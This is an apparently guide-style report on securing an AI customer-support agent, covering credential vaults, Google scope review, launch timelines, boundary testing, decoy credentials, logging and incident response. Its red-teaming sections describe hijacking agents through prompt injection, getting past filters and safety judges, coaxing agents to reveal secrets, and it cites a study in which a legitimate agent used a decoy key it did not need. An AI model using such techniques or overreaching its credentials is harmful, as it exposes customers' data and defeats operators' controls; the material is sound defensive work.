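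In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority from the cardholder. A thief who steals a payment token has no such authority. An agent that a customer told to buy a scanner has some, and it is uncertain whether buying the wrong scanner, or buying one because of a hostile listing, falls outside it. A signed mandate could help the customer by showing that the agent exceeded her limits, or help the shop by showing that she approved the purchase.

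The payment protocols mostly leave others to decide who is accountable when an agent makes a mistake. AP2 provides signed records as evidence for deciding whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or the payment companies should be accountable, but its specification doesn't cover how to use those records in a dispute. OpenAI's protocol is clearer about refunds and chargebacks (payments reversed after a cardholder's dispute), which remain the responsibility of the merchant and its payment provider. The merchant therefore has to handle the dispute even if the agent made the mistake, though it might later try to recover the loss from someone else.

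American Express has promised to cover some agent errors, under conditions described in ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). The customer must have authorised a registered agent, the agent must have sent Amex the customer's authenticated instructions, and the customer must first try to return the purchase where possible. Claims may fail if the instructions were subjective, such as a request for the "best" product. Amex says it will provide the protection "in the future" and has not yet published full terms.

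In October, Amex also published Intent Intelligence, its recommended method for recording those instructions. The customer approves the merchant, budget and other conditions before the agent buys, and these instructions then limit the payment credential the agent receives, according to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*. The card issuer sees the instructions before the purchase, so it can stop a payment that doesn't match them. The framework had no live integrations when it was published.

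The support firm can most simply avoid these disputes by having the agent find the scanner and the customer pay for it herself in the shop's ordinary checkout. AP2's specification notes that a conventional online purchase can often replace the mandate procedure when the user is present. The agent could still recommend the wrong scanner, but the firm would never hold the customer's card or a token that can charge it.

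## When to settle the credential design: before or after launch

The support firm cannot build every control described so far before the agent answers its first email, so it has to choose which to build first. Practitioners disagree most about when to settle the credential path. Some would settle it before launch because so much other software depends on it. Others would give the agent broad access, learn what it is useful for and then cut that access back. Government guidance recommends launching in stages and expanding access as the controls prove effective.

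### The case for each order

Scalekit's *The Tool Calling Auth Stack* argues for settling credentials first. Scalekit sells a credential vault for agents, so it has an interest in the answer. It argues that most other controls depend on which program holds the token. If the harness holds it, the agent's developers must write code that renews tokens, keeps each customer's tokens apart, checks what each token permits, detects when a customer withdraws consent and records who authorised each action. They must also repeat much of that work for every service they connect. A vault does these jobs in one place, and the harness only has to name the account to use.

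Token renewal can fail when several processes try it at once. Scalekit's *Who Holds the Token?* describes an agent with three parallel processes that shared one refresh token for the messaging service Slack, which was set to replace the token after each use. When their access token expired, all three processes tried to renew it. One succeeded, which made the old refresh token invalid, so the other two failed. The workflow carried on with half of its later tool calls missing, and the investigation took four days. A vault avoids this by letting only one process renew a token at a time. The OAuth standard allows providers to replace refresh tokens but doesn't require it, so the failure affects only some services. Scalekit says the standard makes every refresh token single-use, but its own table lists Google's as stable.

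The company Every takes the opposite view. It gave Claudie broad access first and restricted it later, and it advises other companies to do the same because it considers this the fastest way to find out what an agent can do. It sees every security decision as also a decision about capability, so a team that starts with tight limits may never discover the agent's most useful work.

Claudie works for colleagues, and Every could ban it from sending email. The company still reconsidered the risk after attackers hid malicious code in two popular npm packages, ready-made JavaScript that developers build into their programs, in March 2026. The problem ended within hours of its discovery, but an agent that installs packages by itself, with real credentials, could have run the code in that time. Every's guide now says the strongest form of limited access is to keep the agent's tokens behind a service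 that the agent can call but can't read. The guide therefore recommends both broad access at the start and the credential design that Scalekit wants a team to settle first.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend launching in phases. The agent starts with limited access and little independence, and gains more as its operators learn its limits. They evaluate it regularly to decide when to expand or reduce its access. The agencies set no test scores or waiting periods for moving between phases, so each firm has to choose its own.

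However, the agencies' prerequisites for the design stage include replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when a job ends, and limiting each credential to the resources, operations and time that the job needs. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only at launch.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because where a token is stored and what it permits are separate choices. While the support firm is still testing with invented data, it could keep a very broad token in the proxy's vault, learn which files the agent needs, and then narrow the token without touching the harness. If the token were in the harness's environment instead, the firm would have to change every tool that read it when it moved the token. Limiting each session to one customer does more to reduce the damage from a hijacked agent than the choice of where to store the token, but that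 choice is harder to change later.

Every's argument about discovery still matters, because invented emails will lack the more unusual requests that real customers send. The firm will find after launch that the agent lacks some permission it needs. If the proxy logs every request it refuses, staff can add the missing permissions one at a time.

### Can a team move its tokens later?

Scalekit calls credential ownership "the only architecturally irrecoverable choice" in its list of controls, and says a team can retrofit all the others at a cost. But in the same article, it answers a question about adding a vault later with "Technically yes". It also cites a finding that only 21.9 percent of teams treat agents as separate identities, and says the rest retrofit their credential design when an enterprise contract requires it. The finding doesn't establish that the rest retrofit, since some may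 never change anything, but if most teams do, retrofitting must be possible.

Scalekit's description of the work is more useful than its slogan. A team that moves its tokens into a vault has to:

- change every tool call so that it passes a reference to an account instead of a token;
- replace its own code for renewing tokens;
- move the stored tokens, encrypting each customer's separately;
- redesign the log to record which account and authorisation each action used.

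This would be a small job for the support agent as designed. The agent uses three outside services besides the model provider, and the firm owns the credentials for all of them. The firm could issue new keys to the proxy, change the three tools and revoke the old keys.

The job would be larger if 500 customers had each connected a Gmail account, because the firm would have 500 refresh tokens to move. A refresh token works only for the application that the customer approved. If the new vault used its vendor's registration with Google, the firm would have to ask all 500 customers for consent again. The firm can avoid this by registering the application in its own name and having the vault use that registration.

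Scalekit points out that if log entries don't record whose authorisation the agent used, nobody can reconstruct that information later. Moving a token also leaves behind any copies in old logs and backups, so the firm should revoke the token and issue a new one. If a customer granted it, the firm must ask for consent again. These are good reasons to decide early, but the firm can still change the design after launch.

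Scalekit itself accepts an agent holding its own tokens if the agent serves a single tenant, runs one process at a time, does internal work with no compliance requirements, and has a team to maintain the renewal code. Claudie comes closer to meeting these conditions than the support agent, which would fail the single-tenant condition once it served more than one customer.

### The redesigns at Anthropic and Browser Use

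Anthropic changed the credential path in Managed Agents, its hosted service, after customers had begun using it. The original design put the harness, the sandbox and the session log in one container. This was easy to build because the agent could edit files directly and the engineers didn't have to design connections between services.

The design was harder to run. If a container failed, its session was lost. If a container stopped responding, engineers couldn't tell whether the fault lay in the harness, the network or the container. To find out, they had to open a command line inside a container that often held user data, so in practice they could not debug it. Customers who wanted Claude to work in their private networks had to link those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves. The design also exposed tokens, which Anthropic describes as a weakness, though it does not report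 an actual theft.

Anthropic moved the harness out of the container, and the harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool. The session log is stored separately, and a replacement harness can resume from the last recorded event. Anthropic also moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. It had considered leaving narrower tokens in the container, but decided that this would rely on an assumption about what Claude could not do with a limited token, which might not hold for a more capable model.

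The redesign also made the service faster. Previously, every session waited for a container to start, even if the agent never ran code. The redesign cut the median wait for the first output by about 60 percent and the 95th-percentile wait, which only the slowest 5 percent of sessions exceed, by more than 90 percent. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) reports that customers can now also run the sandbox inside their own network while Anthropic runs the harness.

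Browser Use changed its isolation design in two steps, and neither followed a leak. Cundric considered the first arrangement, which isolated only the tool, secure. But the harness shared a server with the company's public API, so every software update to the server killed all running agents, and an agent that used too much memory slowed the API for everyone.

The company therefore moved the whole agent into a micro-VM and sent its requests through the control plane. This changed how the agent called models, transferred files and stored conversations. The sandbox now sends only new messages, and the control plane adds the earlier ones from its database. If a sandbox fails, another can continue the conversation.

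About six months later, the company switched its micro-VM supplier from Unikraft to Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore. Cundric's main reasons are that demand jumps from almost nothing to thousands of agents at once and that the rest of the company's systems already ran on Amazon's cloud. The control plane still held the credentials after the switch.

The supplier was easy to replace because little of the agent's code depended on it. The same software already ran in Docker containers on developers' laptops and in Unikraft's micro-VMs in production, and one setting switched between them. AgentCore needs only two kinds of call, one to give a session a task and one to stop it.

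A new runtime's network rules still need to be rechecked. Browser Use's AgentCore sandboxes are allowed to connect to public web addresses, which they need to control browsers and transfer files. A hijacked agent would find no service keys to steal, but it might be able to send out the files it was working on.

The two cases show that a company can retrofit a credential boundary, and that Browser Use found its runtime easier to replace than the boundary. Neither company's account includes the time or money the work took. Both companies build agent infrastructure, and companies whose migrations fail seldom publish the details, so a support firm with a few programmers will probably find the work harder.

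### Google's review of mail and file access

Some decisions have to come early because other organisations take weeks to respond. Google reviews applications that ask for access to people's mail and files, but the support agent can probably avoid this review while it reads only the firm's own inbox. Google's *Restricted scope verification* exempts applications used only within the developer's organisation, provided the organisation owns the project and marks it as internal.

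The exemption ends when outsiders connect their accounts. If the firm's customers want the agent for their own support desks, it would read their Gmail inboxes and Drive folders, and the length of the review would depend on the scopes the firm requests. The table combines categories from Nango, which sells software for connecting applications, with the estimates in Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

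| What the agent may do | Google's category | Review | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Drive files that the user picks | Non-sensitive | Name, logo and web domain | 2–3 business days |
| Send Gmail messages | Sensitive | Purpose and use of the data | 10 business days |
| Read Gmail or search all of Drive | Restricted | Purpose, use of the data and a security assessment | 6 weeks |

The firm can't apply with only a design, because Google requires a video that shows users granting access and the application using each sensitive or restricted scope. The firm also has to explain why a narrower scope would not be enough, and its product must be a type that Google allows to use restricted scopes. Google forbids developers to use this data to train or improve general AI models, so the firm should check its contract with the model provider before it applies.

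An application that handles restricted data on a server also needs a Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA) from an authorised laboratory. Google's *Security Assessment* describes this as the final step, which starts when Google contacts the developer. Google does not make clear whether its six-week estimate includes the assessment, so it is safer to allow six weeks plus the time the assessment takes.

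Google, not the developer, decides which of two assurance levels applies. Both levels have the same requirements but use different methods of assessment, according to *Assurance Levels* from the App Defense Alliance, the industry group that runs CASA. At level 2, the laboratory tests the application, the infrastructure it runs on and anywhere it stores user data.

Google charges nothing for the assessment, and developers agree a price with the laboratory. App Defense Alliance's *CASA Authorized Assessors* listed nine laboratories in October 2025. One of them, TAC Security, publishes its prices in *Google CASA Partner*. A basic level 1 assessment costs $675 and takes two to three weeks, while a $4,500 package takes one to two weeks. Level 2 costs $5,400 and takes two to four weeks. Developers have to repeat the assessment at least every 12 months, even if the application hasn't changed.

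Google does not guarantee its estimates. In the forum thread *CASA Assessment Required, but Instruction Email Not Received*, a developer who wanted read-only access to Drive waited about a week for the first email. Google then took about two more weeks to check the product, its branding and its privacy policy, after which the developer was still waiting to hear from the assessors. Others had received no email at all. People whose applications go smoothly rarely post in such threads, so these cases don't show the average wait, but they are a reason to leave spare time.

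The firm can run a small trial while it waits. According to Google's *Manage App Audience*, the trial can include up to 100 test users, each of whom must renew consent every seven days. A customer's administrator can remove both limits for that organisation by marking the application as trusted, although Google generally discourages this for unverified applications. The firm should not publish the application unverified, because Google would then show users a warning and allow only 100 new users over the project's lifetime, with no way to reset the count.

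### Changing scopes after launch

Suppose the firm launches its agent with permission to send mail and later wants it to read Drive folders. Google's *Requesting additional permissions* recommends asking for each permission when the user first needs a feature that requires it. Customers who never use Drive with the agent would then never see the request for Drive access.

The second request can confuse users. GMass, which makes a mailing tool for Gmail, wanted to ask for access to Google Sheets only when a user clicked the button for it. It found that Google's consent screen listed the old permission along with the new one, so users seemed to be granting everything again. The support firm has taught its customers to distrust unexpected requests for access, so it should warn them before they see such a screen.

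New sensitive or restricted scopes also need Google's approval, and a new restricted scope may need another security assessment. If the application requests a scope before approval, users see the unverified-application warning, and Google disables sign-in for new users once the 100-user limit is reached. The firm should therefore wait for approval before releasing the feature.

Requesting every scope at the start isn't a solution, because Google wants to see each one in use. In *Google Sensitive Scopes and Restricted Scopes verification request ( CASA )*, a developer describes passing the assessment and then adding more than 150 sensitive scopes and 19 restricted ones. After a month without an update, the developer cut the list to 20 sensitive and nine restricted scopes. It's unclear whether the long list caused the delay, but each extra scope gives Google more to check.

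### Payment providers and customers' reviews

The support agent pays refunds through an account the firm already has, so the firm may need only a new credential with tighter limits. If the firm changes provider, or lets the agent buy things with customers' cards, the provider will probably want to review the business and its plans. How long the review takes depends on the provider and on what the firm sells, so the firm should ask the provider for a date while it is still designing the agent.

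Large customers may run their own security reviews before they give an agent access to their data. Many ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines a company's controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report covers how well they worked over a period, often several months. TAC Security advertises a Type I audit in two to four weeks. Adding one to its basic level 1 assessment raises the price from $675 to $3,375, while its level 2 package costs $5,400 with or without the audit.

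No auditor can shorten the observation period for a Type II report, and the period can't begin until the controls exist. If the firm adds proper logging three months after launch, its Type II report will be ready at least three months later than if it had launched with that logging.

According to Scalekit, reviewers may pick a record that the agent opened and ask for evidence that the right person had authorised the credential and that it was still valid at the time. Scalekit mentions a $400,000 contract that stalled because a company couldn't answer questions about how its home-made system revoked access and controlled scopes. This is a vendor's anecdote, but the firm can prepare for such questions with little effort. For each tool call, the log should record the session, the customer, the credential's identifier, its issue and expiry times, and the permission used, but never the credential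 itself.

### Working back from a June launch

Suppose the firm wants to let customers connect their own Gmail accounts from Monday 7 June 2027. It needs restricted scopes, expects a level 2 assessment and allows three weeks for problems. Eight weeks of building is an assumption, and a team new to this work may need more.

| Dates | The firm's work | Outside bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 7–18 December 2026 | Choose the agent's identity, token storage, scopes and log fields | Ask the payment provider what it requires |
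| 4 January–26 February 2027 | Build the proxy and a working Gmail connection, using test accounts | Payment provider's review, if needed |
| 1–5 March | Run the agent on the firm's own support desk for one customer | Google checks the name, logo and domain |
| 8 March–16 April | Add support-desk customers in small groups | Google reviews the restricted scopes |
| 19 April–14 May | Begin refunds, with staff approving each one | Security assessment and SOC 2 Type I audit |
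| 17 May–4 June | Fix faults and answer customers' security questions | Time for delays |
| 7 June | Open the Gmail connection to customers | |

The calendar takes 26 weeks, so the firm has to choose its scopes in December, six months before customers can use them. The support desk can start in March because it uses only the firm's own accounts. Each expansion should wait until the agent passes the tests for that stage, even if its scheduled date has arrived.

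A late change of scope would delay the launch. If the team discovered on 19 April that it needed another restricted scope, Google's review would start again. Six weeks of review and four of assessment would end on 25 June, almost three weeks after the planned launch.

A different design could avoid most of the wait. Each customer could forward its support mail to an address that the firm runs, and pick the Drive files the agent may open. The agent would then need only the sensitive scope for sending mail, and would never have access to the rest of the customer's inbox. Google's estimate for that scope is ten business days instead of six weeks, with no security assessment. The launch could therefore move eight weeks earlier, to 12 April. However, the firm would have to store and protect the forwarded mail, and customers might find forwarding less convenient.

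### What to fix at each stage

The firm already stores files for 500 customers, so even a trial with one customer could expose the others' files if the agent can reach them. Staff can copy that customer's 40 files into a separate store and give the agent access to nothing else. The firm then has until the second customer joins to finish the software that ties each session to the right folder.

The last rows of the table cover choices that can wait. The agent needs a sandbox from the day it opens its first attachment, but the firm can change the type or supplier later, as Browser Use did.

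| Decision | Settle it before | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for the agent | Real customer data | Old logs cannot show who acted |
| Tokens held outside the harness and sandbox | Real customer data | Copies stay in logs and backups after a move |
| Log fields for each tool call | Real customer data | Nobody can reconstruct missing records |
| Limits on sending, and backups out of the agent's reach | Real customer data | Staff cannot recall an email or restore a file that has no copy |
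| Sessions that each open one verified customer's folder | A second tenant | One mistake could show a customer someone else's contract |
| A fresh sandbox for each email | A second tenant | Code from one customer's file could reach the next customer's data |
| Refund limits and protection against repeated payments | Payments | Money leaves as soon as the provider accepts a request |
| A payment credential that staff can revoke separately | Payments | Staff can stop refunds while the agent still answers mail |
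| gVisor or a micro-VM, and which supplier | Can wait | The proxy keeps the credentials whichever the firm uses |
| Tokens tied to a cryptographic key | Can wait | Short-lived session tokens already limit theft |
| Signed mandates for purchases | Can wait | Refunds do not need them, and the protocols are still changing |
| Scopes for features the firm has not built | Can wait | Google wants to see each feature working |

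## Testing the boundaries, watching them and cutting access off

The support firm relies on rules and settings for protection, and any of them could be wrong without anyone noticing. Before the agent handles real mail, the team should test the running system against every threat in its table.

Thakker, in the interview with Help Net Security, recommends testing the system around the model instead of the model. The testers assume that an injection has worked, then measure how far a hijacked agent gets, which controls hold and how long it takes anyone to notice. They don't need to persuade a model to misbehave, because a short script can take its place and send the harness the tool calls an attacker would want. For each threat, the testers write down the control that should stop it, the request that tests the control and the result that counts as a pass.

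### Five expected refusals

The tests run on a copy of the system that has the live settings, invented customers and the payment service's test mode.

| Forbidden request | What should stop it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Open "../13/contract.pdf" in customer 12's session | The proxy, and a file credential that opens one folder | Customer 13's text never reaches the context |
| Reply to customer 12 with an outside address in the bcc field | The policy program | A test mailbox at that address receives nothing |
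| Refund $201, then request two $100 refunds on different orders at once, with $2,400 of the day's $2,500 spent | The policy program | Staff receive the $201 request, and the payment service pays exactly one $100 refund |
| Search the code sandbox and the harness for secrets, then try each one from another machine | The proxy, which keeps the real credentials elsewhere | Every service refuses everything the testers found |
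| Delete last night's backup with each credential that the harness or proxy holds | The separate backup account | Every attempt fails, and staff can restore the backup |

Each test needs a matching request that should succeed, such as opening customer 12's own contract. Otherwise a broken connection that blocks every request would look like perfect security. Testers should also check the result at its destination, because a harness might report a refusal even though the mail service has already sent the message.

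Where two controls protect the same thing, the team should test them separately. For the first test, the team can switch off the proxy's path check in the copy and confirm that the file service still refuses forbidden paths.

Three threats in the table need separate tests. For the impostor, a tester sends an email with customer 12's address forged in the sender line, and the intake program should not open a session. For the careless member of staff, a tester pastes in a prompt that exports every folder, and the agent should get only the current customer's files. For the poisoned note, the script saves a note with an unusual phrase in one session, and the phrase should not appear in another customer's session. The support agent would fail the last test because nothing yet separates one customer's notes from another's. The firm could store each customer's notes separately or remove the notes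 feature.

Most of these tests need only one run because a fixed rule gives the same answer every time. The test of two simultaneous refunds needs repeating because its result depends on timing. Tests with a live model need far more runs. If 20 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 16 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

Thakker would run the known cases automatically whenever someone adds a tool or connector. Human testers can then look for routes that nobody has written a test for.

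### What NVIDIA's red team found

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes what human testers found in six months of attacking agents, from simple coding tools to assistants that are always on. When an agent proved exploitable, the red team usually found the same failures, whichever harness it used:

- The agent answered anyone on the internal network, even when it held one person's credentials.
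- Its tools let an attacker run arbitrary code.
- Nothing restricted its outgoing network connections.
- Its environment contained secrets in plain text.

Two controls slowed the testers. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test. Strict egress rules prevented the testers from opening a direct connection to the machine, so they had to work through the agent. This meant getting past output filters and restarting sessions when the agent began refusing, which made their attacks slower and less reliable.

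Egress rules did not stop every leak, however, because they had to leave the chat open, and the testers persuaded several agents to reveal secrets there. The testers also regularly got round both instructions in the prompt and second models that judged whether a request was safe. NVIDIA recommends recent models for such judging, but not as the first line of defence. It ranks restricting access to the agent as the most important control, followed by sandboxing, egress rules and keeping secrets away from the agent.

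NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested or how often each control worked, and one of the sandboxes it recommends is its own. Its findings still show where a support desk is most exposed. The intake program can reject unverified senders, but a dishonest customer will get through. The agent's reply to that customer could leak secrets, just as NVIDIA's chat window could, so the test for secrets should search the agent's replies as well as its network traffic.

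### Telling the agent's actions from a person's

A successful prompt injection may leave no sign of a break-in, because the agent makes permitted calls with its own valid credential. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of a customer chatbot tricked into revealing another user's data through a request that looks like any other completed request at the network level.

An agent that uses a person's account is even harder to trace, as Auth0, which sells login software, also warns. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68 percent of organisations surveyed could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's.

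The support agent has its own identity, so its log can separate who acted, for whom, and what set the action off. An entry for an emailed contract might look like this:

```
actor         support-agent
acting for    customer 12
started by    email 8841, from outside the firm
read so far   email 8841, contract.pdf
request       send_reply to the address on record, contract.pdf attached
decision      allowed under rule 14
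approved by   nobody
credential    session 5520, issued 10:40, expires 10:55
```

If a member of staff sent the same contract herself, the first line would contain her name. If she asked the agent to send it, the agent would still be the actor, but "started by" would show her name and her task. The entry should also identify the model and the version of the standing instructions, since both change.

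Security Boulevard (2026) recommends recording whether user input or outside data influenced a sensitive action. The harness can't determine what influenced the action, but it can list what the model had read beforehand. Once staff identify a hostile email, they can use that list to find every session in which the model read it.

The log should also include refusals, because they may be the only sign of an attack that failed. The six agencies led by the Australian Signals Directorate advise giving agents no write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. They also warn that agents' logs are large and repetitive. The firm could keep short entries like the one above for years and the full text of each session for a few months, which would also limit how much customer data it stores.

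A person or a program then has to review the log. In guidance summarised by Help Net Security, Rittenhouse and colleagues advise collecting at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning rules that detect unusual behaviour, which would be about 6,000 emails for the support agent. Some alarms don't need this period. Normal work never produces a request for another tenant's folder, so the first such request can suspend the session automatically. Rittenhouse and colleagues call this kind of switch a circuit breaker and want it to act without waiting for a person to confirm.

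### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake key that gives no access and raises an alarm when someone uses it. It can reveal an intruder whose other requests all look ordinary, as long as nobody has a legitimate reason to use it.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, measured what decoys add to ordinary security. A small language model played the attacker against a mock records service that leaked its real key on a debugging page. The results over 60 sessions were:

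| Debugging page | Sessions in which the attacker exported records | Sessions in which the service cut the attacker off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Offers a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All the prevention came from removing the leak, and the decoy added only detection. The decoy's position also mattered. In an earlier trial with another model, Ghifiardi left the real leak in place and put decoys elsewhere on the service. The attacker ignored the decoys and took the real key. A decoy therefore works best where an attacker would expect to find a real credential.

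One legitimate agent also found and used the decoy key, even though it already had the correct one, and lost its access. This weakens the claim in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) that any call to a decoy tool, with a name such as "admin_shell", is certain proof of injection. Ghifiardi's agent ran on a small model and used a decoy key rather than a decoy tool, so the result may not apply to larger models or to tools. It is still a good reason to make the automatic response reversible, like Ghifiardi's 15-minute suspension.

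Decoys can also help detect an agent leaking credentials from its own context. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) combines three detectors. One examines the model's internal activity before it writes anything, another searches the output for planted decoys, and the third adds up small leaks over a whole conversation.

The decoy search alone caught 30 percent of attacks contained in a single message and raised no false alarms. The full system caught 94 percent and raised false alarms on 1.8 percent of harmless requests. A firm that uses a hosted model usually can't see the model's internal activity, so it can't run the detector that relies on it. Without that detector, the system caught 71 percent of the attacks and raised false alarms on 0.8 percent of harmless requests. At that rate, the support desk would get one or two false alarms a day from 200 emails, if each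 email counted as one request.

Slow leaks were harder to catch with decoys. In 50 conversations where the secret leaked a little at a time, the cumulative detector caught 90 percent and the decoy search caught only 6 percent. Chauhan and Revankar call these results preliminary because they wrote the conversations themselves and the set was small.

Their system also doesn't examine the contents of tool calls, which is a serious gap because many agents use their credentials there. The support firm's policy program already reads every tool call, so it could search each one for decoys.

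If an attacker finds *m* real keys and *k* decoys and picks one at random, the chance of picking a decoy is *k*/(*m* + *k*). With four decoys and one real key, that chance is 80 percent. The support agent's harness contains no real service keys, so any service key an attacker finds there will be a decoy.

### Shutting the agent off

When an alarm turns out to be real, staff need a procedure they have already practised. A document on incident response published by NIST warns that improvised containment can do more damage than the attacker, for example by shutting down something that other systems depend on. It recommends deciding in advance what each option would cost the business and who may accept that cost. For the support agent, the procedure would be:

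1. **Stop the session.** The proxy rejects the session's token, and the harness's container is frozen but not deleted, since it may hold evidence. If staff can't tell which session is responsible, they stop them all and answer new mail themselves.
2. **Revoke the tokens.** Staff revoke any mail, file or payment credential that the attacker may have reached, including refresh tokens.
3. **Block egress.** The firewall closes the harness's connections, and staff cancel any queued email. This keeps a hijacked program from sending what it has already read, though it can't stop a thief who is using a stolen token elsewhere.
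4. **Preserve the logs.** Staff copy the logs, the frozen container and the current rules to storage that the agent's credentials can't open.
5. **Check stored memory.** Staff inspect everything the agent could write to, such as notes, reply templates and shared settings, and restore versions from before the attack.
6. **Notify customers.** The log shows which customers' files the session opened, so the firm can tell each one what the attacker may have seen.

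Rittenhouse and colleagues would revoke credentials, block egress, disable tools and restrict data all at once. The firm should therefore make a single command carry out the first three steps, since an attacker can use the minutes between them. For suspected misuse, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests a milder option: switching the agent to read-only tools and requiring approval for high-impact actions. This suits uncertain cases because staff can easily undo it.

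The fifth step is the easiest to forget. Thakker points out that issuing new credentials doesn't remove an instruction the attacker got the agent to save. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) has a separate playbook for attacks on an agent's memory.

Whether the firm must notify anyone depends on what happened. Zenity's *AI Incident Response* treats a blocked injection as a success for the defences, a completed unauthorised action as an incident, and a confirmed data theft as a breach with its own notification duties. Under EU data protection law, a company generally has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to its regulator. A supplier that handles the data on its customers' behalf must tell those customers without undue delay.

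Thakker suggests rehearsing a quiet attack. The most expensive agent incident he had seen that year was easier to notice. Agents on one engineer's account spent about $500,000 on cloud services in roughly 36 hours, which eventually showed up on the bill. In his exercise, a hijacked support agent leaks other customers' records in its replies, a few at a time over a week. The organiser reveals a customer's complaint, then an odd pattern in the logs, then the hostile ticket. At each stage, staff have to decide what to do based only on what they know so far, including whether they can stop the agent without closing the support desk.

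### How long a stolen token stays useful

A stolen token works for the rest of its life, or for the time staff take to notice the theft plus the time revocation takes, whichever is shorter.

Microsoft gives realistic values for two of these. Its access tokens last one hour by default. Some of its services accept tokens for up to 28 hours because they keep checking whether an administrator has revoked them. A revocation can take up to 15 minutes to reach those services. The time to notice varies much more. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, detecting and responding to agent incidents took hours and even days.

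The table assumes that the thief takes the credential as soon as the service issues it, and that revocation takes effect 15 minutes after staff notice the theft.

| Stolen credential | Staff notice in 10 minutes | In 4 hours | In 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute token | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| One-hour token that nobody can revoke early | 1 h | 1 h | 1 h |
| 28-hour token with revocation checks | 25 min | 4 h 15 min | 28 h |
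| Permanent key | 25 min | 4 h 15 min | 72 h 15 min |
| Refresh token that yields the one-hour tokens above | 1 h 25 min | 5 h 15 min | 73 h 15 min |

The refresh token is the worst to lose because the thief can use it to get one last access token just before staff revoke it. The 28-hour token is safer than the one-hour token if staff react within minutes, but much more dangerous if they take days.

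Suppose a thief copies ten files a minute, and staff take 15 minutes to revoke a credential after noticing the theft. With a permanent key to all 20,000 files, the thief gets 250 if staff notice after ten minutes, 2,550 if they notice after four hours, and every file if they notice after three days. With a token for one customer, the thief has all 40 of that customer's files within four minutes, before anyone is likely to react. Fast revocation therefore matters most for broad credentials, while a narrow credential limits the damage even when staff are slow.

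The firm should time a real revocation before launch. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that administrators can end a suspicious application's access to Microsoft services early only if its tokens carry a particular marker, so the firm needs to check that its agent's tokens do. Removing the agent from a permission group is a poor substitute, since Microsoft says such changes can take up to a day. False alarms also cause delays, because Microsoft's mail service typically takes 35 to 40 minutes to recognise a user account that an administrator has disabled and then re-enabled.

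### Tokens left behind by retired agents

If someone steals a token that belongs to an agent the firm no longer runs, nobody is likely to notice. Pan, in *Credentials Residue*, describes an auditor who finds an unknown application with access to a company's Google files. The application is a meeting summariser that the company dropped six months earlier. The team had deleted its code but left its access, accounts and stored data in place. Pan estimates that deleting an agent's code removes perhaps a fifth of what the agent created.

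According to Unified.to, Google's refresh tokens can stop working after six months without use. Six months is a long time to leave a mailbox open, and a forgotten scheduled job could keep the token valid even longer by using it.

Few companies seem to have a formal process for retiring agents. In Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), only 21 percent of the 418 people surveyed said their company had one. The 82 percent in the title had discovered at least one unknown agent in the past year. Token Security, which sells products for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the figures may overstate the problem.

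Pan's remedy starts at launch, when the team gives each agent an identifier and labels every account, key, data store and alert with it, so that staff can later find them all with one search. When the support firm retires its agent, it should revoke the credentials first, then delete the accounts and application registrations. It should also check saved notes and test sets made from real emails, because they may contain personal data that customers have asked the firm to erase. The firm should keep the audit log and finish by trying each old credential to confirm that it no longer works.

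The six agencies recommend keeping a register of approved agents and regularly comparing it with the agents that are running. If the firm's services refuse any agent missing from the register, staff can also cut off an agent by removing its entry, even if they have overlooked its tokens.

### Changes that reopen the threat model

Agents in service also change. AWS lists updated models, revised prompts, new tools and new data sources as changes that can each introduce new failures, and recommends repeating evaluations throughout an agent's life. For the support agent, four kinds of change should send the team back to its threat table:

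| Change | What the team should ask | What it should test again |
|---|---|---|
| New connector | Who can write to the data it returns, and can it send data out? | A forbidden request for each of its functions |
| New model or instructions | Does the agent use its tools differently or trigger more false alarms? | Attacks on the live model, and the alarm settings |
| New tenant | Can the intake program tell this customer from others with similar names? | File requests between the new tenant and existing ones, in both directions |
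| New permission | What is the worst a hijacked agent could do with it? | The new limit, and the time it takes to revoke the permission |

Opening the Gmail connection to customers in June would make at least two of these changes, because the agent would gain a new connector and permission to read other companies' mail. The limits that protect the firm's own inbox would not automatically cover those mailboxes, so the team should draw a new map before adding rows to the old table.

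A supplier may make changes that the firm did not decide on, such as replacing a model but keeping its name, or adding a delete function to a connector that could previously only read. The firm should ask for a fixed model version where the provider offers one. When the harness starts, it can also compare each connector's functions with the approved list and block any that the team has not reviewed.
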